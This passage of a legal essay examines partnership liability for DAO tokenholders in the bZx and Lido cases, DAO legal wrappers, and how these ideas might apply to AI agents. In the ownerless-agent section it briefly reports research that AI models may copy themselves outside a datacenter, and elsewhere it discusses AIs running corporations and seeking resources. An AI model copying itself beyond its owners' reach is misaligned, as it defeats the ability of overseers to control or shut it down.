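| Bought $50 of tokens and never voted | Partner | Not a member | Not a partner |
| Bought $50 of tokens and voted once | Partner | Member | Probably not a partner |
| Fund with a large stake that never votes or comments | Partner | Not a member | Unclear |
| Fund with a large stake that votes and advises | Partner | Member | Partner |

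The third row is unclear because the theory is about the *capacity* to participate, which a fund with 10% of the votes has even if it never uses them. Yet Chhabria looked mainly at what each firm had done or promised to do, and dismissed the one that had apparently done nothing. A cautious investor might conclude that it is safest to buy a lot of tokens and stay out of governance. Mersinger's objection to the CFTC's rule applies here too, and users' money is probably no safer in a DAO whose largest holders are afraid to vote.

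The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, had trouble seeing which token holders count as partners. Every LDO token carries a vote, so it is hard to explain why governance rights make some holders partners and not others. The natural distinction is the size of the holding, but Chhabria didn't say how large a holding makes someone a partner.

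Miles Jennings, the general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, objected that under the ruling any participation, "even posting in a forum", could make a DAO's members liable, according to DL News. Jennings's employer was one of the defendants, but the objection has some basis, since Chhabria counted an opinion about Lido's focus, among other things, against the firm.

The forum post was only a small part of the case against Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had also spent $70 million on LDO and publicly promised to take part in governance, and Chhabria inferred from the size of the purchase that its participation could be meaningful. Someone with 132 tokens who posts in a forum looks much more like Samuels, whom Chhabria declined to treat as a partner. So the order doesn't support liability for a forum post alone.

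The ruling leaves open whether every LDO holder is a partner. Chhabria wrote that the evidence might eventually show a partnership of only the founders, or one that includes everyone who has voted or "who holds any LDO". In a footnote, he noted that Samuels's theory differs from the one Burns accepted, but he didn't criticize Burns. He didn't need to choose between the two theories because Samuels wasn't arguing for the broader one.

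Chhabria did not have to follow Burns or Orrick, since federal trial judges don't bind one another. California's courts have final authority over what the state's partnership law means. It is still persuasive that several judges reached similar results, but all of these rulings came early in a case or by default.

In February 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, decided a related case, *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, without deciding the partnership question. People who had lost money on scam tokens had sued the developers of a decentralized exchange and its investors. As Donoho describes it, the court held that someone who only writes the code through which others trade is not a seller of the tokens. Chhabria had already distinguished the trial court's ruling in *Risley* because the scam tokens came from strangers, whereas Lido had issued the token that Samuels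 bought.

### Legal wrappers

A DAO can protect its members from most of this personal liability by adopting a legal wrapper, which is a registered or statutory entity. Goldman essentially told Lido's investors that they should have had one. Several states have passed laws to make wrappers easier to adopt for organizations whose members change and are often anonymous.

Wyoming acted first, with a law that lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. The law took effect on 1 July 2021, about a month before bZx announced that it would become a DAO. A DAO that registers must state in its founding document that it is a DAO, keep a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and publicly identify the smart contracts that run it. It must also warn members that their rights may differ from those in an ordinary LLC. In return, members get an LLC's usual protection from the company's debts.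 If the DAO approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, it must dissolve. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022, under which either the members or smart contracts can manage the company.

Utah's act, in force since January 2024, created a separate type of entity for DAOs. The DAO's software must be open-source and tested, its bylaws must be understandable to ordinary people, and outsiders must have a way to contact it. The act shields members from liability, with an unusual exception. If a DAO refuses to obey a court judgment, the members who voted against complying are liable for the money, in proportion to their voting rights. This rule is sensible because members control the treasury and could otherwise vote not to pay after losing a lawsuit.

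An LLC was still a poor fit for DAOs that didn't want to register with a state or keep track of their members. In 2024 Wyoming created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, which Jennings had promoted. A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose, and members can form one by agreement without filing founding documents. It can own property, sue and be sued, and its members aren't liable for its debts just because they hold its tokens. Tokenholders of Uniswap, a large decentralized exchange, voted to adopt one in September 2025.

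Despite the word "nonprofit" in its name, a DUNA can run a profitable business. It must put the profits toward its common purpose and can't pay them out as dividends, but it may pay members reasonable amounts for their work. The ban on dividends could be a real sacrifice for a DAO like Lido if its holders expected a share of the $50 million a year. But the bZx plaintiffs had used the mere possibility of such payments as evidence of a partnership.

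Under each of these laws, an injured outsider can still sue the entity and collect from its treasury, and people remain liable for their own wrongdoing. Courts can also sometimes hold an LLC's owners liable if they have abused the company form.

If bZx had been a Wyoming DAO LLC in November 2021, its users could have sued the company and perhaps the developer who opened the attachment, but they would have had no partnership claim against Hashed or AGE. The treasury's spendable tokens would have covered only a fraction of the users' losses, and these laws don't require a DAO to carry insurance or hold a reserve to cover the rest.

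A liability shield shifts losses from tokenholders to users, who may not know whether the platform they use has one. One defense is that ordinary companies also fail owing more than they have, and that suing thousands of anonymous partners isn't a reliable way to get paid either. The shield also has to be in place before something goes wrong. If bZx was a partnership on the day of the theft, registering an LLC the following week would not have released its partners from what they already owed.

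## What the DAO cases are used to argue about AI agents

Few people writing about AI liability cite *Sarcuni* by name, and the clearest examples come from crypto businesses. Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), a guide from an investment firm, lists the bZx suit among four negligence cases over crypto losses but doesn't use it to argue about partnership. BlockEden.xyz's *When AI Agents Own Assets* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, applies the partnership theory to AI agents. The post is a poor guide to the law because it treats the default judgment against Ooki DAO as settling the matter.

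Other work draws on DAO law in general. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* uses the Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah statutes to argue that the DAO LLC may be a precursor to legal personhood for AI. An online essay, *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, points out that software can already hold tokens and sign transactions, and that many state laws let tokenholders run a company by voting. Both are about whether the law could treat an AI as a person, while *Sarcuni* bears on the more immediate question of who pays when software causes harm.

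The DAO cases are used to argue that people still own, steer and profit from a system even when it is called autonomous. Burns let the suit against Kistner go ahead even though Kistner said bZx had given everything to the community. Chhabria saw Lido as an entity run by people, despite its defenders' claim that it was autonomous software. An AI agent's backers may well offer a similar defense after it loses somebody's money. Sandmark's *AI Agents Can Move Money* quotes a lawyer, Eliaszadeh, who places an AI agent that trades on decentralized platforms "somewhere in the middle" between Ooki DAO and software that nobody controls. Eliaszadeh expects liability to depend on who exercised control.

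That is sensible, but partnership depends on co-ownership as well as control. An engineer employed to run an agent may control it completely without being a partner in the business.

Partnership law also determines only who pays for a wrong, so plaintiffs must first show that someone committed one. In the bZx case, they could identify a developer who opened a malicious attachment. An AI agent that makes a similar mistake can't be negligent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person with duties. Plaintiffs would need to show that a person or company behind it was careless, for example by giving it access to the money without setting a spending limit.

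### A company that runs an agent alone

The partnership theory does not apply if one company owns and runs an agent. Partnerships and unincorporated associations both need two or more persons, as Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* explains. A person injured by the agent can sue the company, but its shareholders are ordinarily not personally liable.

According to Srinivasan (2026), California's AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It gives plaintiffs much of what they would want from the DAO cases without requiring them to prove a partnership. They still have to prove a claim, such as negligence or a defective product.

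Variant uses a hypothetical to show how hard a negligence claim could be to win. A user sends crypto to a personal agent and asks it to profit from price differences between exchanges. The personal agent hires a specialized agent, which misreads the code of a new exchange and sends the money to the wrong function, which locks it forever. The user sues the specialized agent's developer. Many American courts would dismiss the suit because the loss is purely financial, especially if a contract covers the relationship. In *Singh v. Illusory Systems* (2024), a Delaware federal court dismissed a user's negligence claim over a $186 million hack because the terms of use disclaimed liability for hacks.

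The user would have a better chance in California, which recognizes the "special relationship" exception that Burns applied. When a long chain of agents separates the user from a developer, the developer is less likely to have a contract with the user that blocks the claim, but can argue more convincingly that the user was not a foreseeable victim.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment. Herbosch also argues for classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help plaintiffs a good deal, because American courts generally hold manufacturers liable for such defects without proof of carelessness.

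Srinivasan is less confident about existing law when several companies' agents work together. Suppose company X's agent passes a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and their interaction causes harm. Product liability law assumes that someone chose the components in advance, but here the agents chose one another while working. AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defense. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a court may also be unable to tell which one caused the harm.

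Partnership law also helps little here, because companies whose agents exchange tasks don't co-own a business, any more than a restaurant co-owns the firm that delivers its meals. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a log of every handoff, an identifier that traces each agent to its developer, and a rule for dividing liability. One suggested rule is joint and several liability, which would give victims the main advantage of a partnership without their having to prove co-ownership.

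*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the State of California filed against a single developer, OpenAI, on 16 November 2026. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including a July incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

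### A group that owns an agent together

The partnership theory fits best when several people own an agent. Suppose ten friends each put $10,000 into a trading agent, vote on how much risk it may take, and split the profits. They are probably partners, even if they have never heard the term. The case for treating them as partners is stronger in one respect than the case against BZRX holders, because the friends receive profits. The presumption in section 16202, which Burns did not apply, would therefore apply to them.

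The agent's independence would do little to protect the friends from liability. Burns relied on the rule that partners can leave management to one partner, and a business still belongs to its owners when they leave management to software. If a court found that the friends had negligently given the agent settings that led it to cause a stranger a $1 million loss, any one of them might have to pay the whole sum.

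A BlockEden.xyz post goes much further, claiming that people who stake tokens to vote on an agent's strategy are partners, as are people who help train it and, "increasingly," people who supply its data. Burns's order gives some support to the claim about voters but none to the others. A company that sells price data to an agent doesn't co-own the agent's business. Section 16202 presumes that people who receive a share of a business's profits are partners, but it excludes profits paid as wages or contractors' fees.

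Scholars disagree about the analogy even for DAOs. Reyes (2025) questions whether it is warranted, and *Suing a DAO* (Christopher 2025), a study of eleven lawsuits, found that no existing business structure fits a DAO perfectly. A court could accept that ten friends with a trading agent are partners without extending that to ten thousand strangers who bought an agent's token.

### The ai16z lawsuit

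BlockEden.xyz predicted in April 2026 that agent platforms would face class actions modeled on the bZx suit before the end of the year. A DAO supposedly run by AI was sued that same month, but the suit was about false advertising.

The project, ai16z, launched in October 2024 as an investment fund managed by AI. According to *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026), the project invited tokenholders to propose and vote on investments alongside an AI agent called "Marc AIndreessen", a parody of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The token's total value peaked at $2.6 billion on 2 January 2025. By March its price had fallen 92%, and the project later replaced it with ELIZAOS.

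Burwick Law sued in federal court in New York on behalf of people who had bought the tokens. The defendants were the founder, Shaw Walters, Walters's company Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the DAO, and fifty unnamed parties. The plaintiffs alleged that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had marketed as autonomous, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). If that was true, people made the fund's choices, and the case did not require a theory of responsibility for a machine's choices.

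Reports differ on when Burwick filed the suit. Castro gives 16 April, ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* gives 20 April, and Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives 21 April. The 20th seems most likely, because Blockport describes the proposed class as people who bought tokens up to the filing date, and ClaimDepot gives 20 April as the end of that period.

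ClaimDepot lists six claims in the ai16z suit: deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law, unfair competition and false advertising under California law, negligent misrepresentation, and unjust enrichment. Partnership is not on the list, but the plaintiffs could still have alleged it, because it is a theory about who is liable and not a separate claim. The bZx plaintiffs alleged a partnership, and their only claim was negligence. However, none of these accounts of the ai16z suit mentions a partnership allegation, and the plaintiffs had a good reason not to base one on holding tokens, because they held tokens themselves and it could have made them liable too.

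Walters announced on 4 August 2026 that the project had settled by handing over the rest of its treasury. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it. The settlement left no ruling on whether the DAO was a partnership or whether it could be sued as an entity.

Showing that a protocol can be sued at all may be a serious obstacle in that court. In September 2026 Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed another Burwick suit there, over the launch of two other tokens. *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis* (Lyon, 2026) reported that she was not convinced that Meteora, a trading protocol, was an entity that could be sued.

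### An agent that votes a member's tokens

A DAO member might also leave the voting to an AI agent. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, describes a project called Ailve DAO, whose AI can control voting results and pay out funds automatically. The paper warns that agents confined to a DAO may miss changes in the wider economy, and so may owners who trust them too much. Attackers could also trick an agent that was faithfully following its owner's wishes. An owner who leaves voting to an agent has given up a good deal of control and might expect to be less responsible for what the DAO does.

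Burns's order, read literally, leaves the owner's position unchanged, because holding the token is enough to make someone a partner. The CFTC's approach counts people who have voted their tokens as members. Under that approach, the agent's votes should probably count as the owner's, because the owner chose to let the agent vote and a vote affects the DAO in the same way whoever casts it. AB 316 reflects a similar idea, but it limits the defenses available against claims of harm and doesn't determine who belongs to a partnership.

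A harder case is a wallet app that turns on automated voting by default. Partners have to carry on a business together, and it is hard to argue that someone does so just by leaving a default setting on. The degree of automation should matter too. *Toward Web 4.0* sorts agents into assistive, semi-automatic and automatic. If an assistive agent only recommends a vote, the owner is clearly the one participating. With a fully automatic agent, the best evidence of participation would be that the owner switched it on and gave it instructions.

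The "meaningful participation" standard in the Lido case could give odd results when applied to AI agents. An agent could read every proposal, vote on all of them and comment in the forum for someone who holds 132 tokens. Chhabria's reasoning suggests that this would not make the holder a partner, because the holder would still have almost no influence. For a large investor, the agent's record could be decisive. A series of automated votes would have given Samuels something to allege against Robot Ventures, the investor that Chhabria dismissed from the case.

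If thousands of holders used the same company's voting agent, that company might steer the DAO without owning any tokens. The partnership theory would cover the holders but not the company, because the company would not be a co-owner. A plaintiff would have to sue the company on some other ground, such as negligence.

### An agent with no owner

Suppose someone gives an agent its own private keys and some money, and keeps no share of the profits, no vote and no way to shut it down. This may eventually happen. Blycha and colleagues cite research Anthropic published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a datacenter.

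An AI agent that runs a business on its own has no partners. Section 16101 of California's Corporations Code defines a "person" to include individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships, LLCs, associations, government bodies and "any other legal or commercial entity". A court would probably read that last phrase to exclude agents, because everything else on the list is a human being or a body the law already recognizes, though a lawyer could argue that an agent running a business is a commercial entity. If an agent is not a person, one human working with one agent does not make a partnership either.

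The victims could still try to sue whoever launched the agent, who may have been careless to do so without any means of stopping it, or anyone supplying the computers it runs on. The ruling about uncontrolled software that Eliaszadeh contrasts with Ooki DAO appears to be *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). In that case, the federal appeals court for Texas held that the government could not sanction the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from, because nobody could own or control them. The court was interpreting the word "property" in a sanctions law, and did not decide whether people who release such software owe anything to those it harms.

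The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way for software to get much of what legal personhood offers without a new statute. Someone would form an LLC, write an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software directs, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The software would in effect control an entity that can own property and make contracts. Because an LLC is a "person" under section 16101, this one could also be a partner.

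Critics disagree about whether the plan would work. Matthew Scherer argues that Bayern misreads the LLC statutes, many of which dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. Lynn LoPucki thinks software could gain control of a company and worries that criminals would exploit this. If the plan did work, victims could collect whatever the company owned, and no owner would be liable for the rest.

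A legislature could also grant AIs legal personhood. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, imagines a law under which a self-aware AI could serve as a director, manager or partner. An AI partner would be liable for the firm's debts, but creditors would gain little from this unless the AI had its own money.

### Proposals that start from humans or registration

In *Beyond Personhood* (2025), Baeyaert argues against legal personhood for AI, partly because AI is not "a stakeholder with interests of its own". Baeyaert would rely instead on existing doctrines that trace responsibility to humans, but acknowledges the opposing view that limited legal standing could make liability easier to assign for high-risk systems. This approach is similar to that of the DAO rulings and has the same weakness when nobody can identify the humans.

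*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which tactics are off limits, when the agent should check back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Agency law has dealt with such problems for centuries, but it defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for someone else, and an AI is not a person. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify what can go wrong, not as a rule that automatically makes the user liable.

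Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. The problem is worse when a group owns the agent. Tokenholders who vote on its settings once a month can't watch thousands of trades a day, so a negligence case against them might depend on whether they set sensible limits in advance.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of entity owned by humans and run by AIs. The law would recognize an A-corp's actions only if they carried a digital certificate unique to it, and its owners would have to be identifiable. A victim could therefore trace a harmful act to an A-corp and then to its owners, which was not possible with BZRX wallets. The owners could be held responsible where they could reasonably have prevented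 the harm.

The A-corp is also meant to influence the AIs directly. Arbel and colleagues reason that AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the AIs in charge of an A-corp would avoid conduct that might cost it damages. Arbel and colleagues also expect these AIs to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps to lose their resources and disappear. These are predictions about how AIs would behave under rules that don't exist yet. The threat of damages also works poorly against an A-corp with little money, which has little to lose and can't pay its victims.

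*Sarcuni* could give some people a reason to register an A-corp. People who own an agent together without a legal entity risk unlimited personal liability, so an A-corp with limited liability would look attractive. This reason doesn't apply to a company that runs an agent alone, because its owners already have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they discuss legal mandates.

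Registration doesn't ensure that there is money to pay victims. BlockEden.xyz describes a scheme in which agents post collateral before they can operate and lose it if they harm users, while insurers cover larger risks. This would address a problem that the DAO statutes don't. But the people who launch the riskiest agents are the least likely to join voluntarily. BlockEden.xyz similarly concedes that under ERC-8004, a proposed technical standard that links an agent to a human sponsor, the listed sponsor could be a throwaway address or a shell company.
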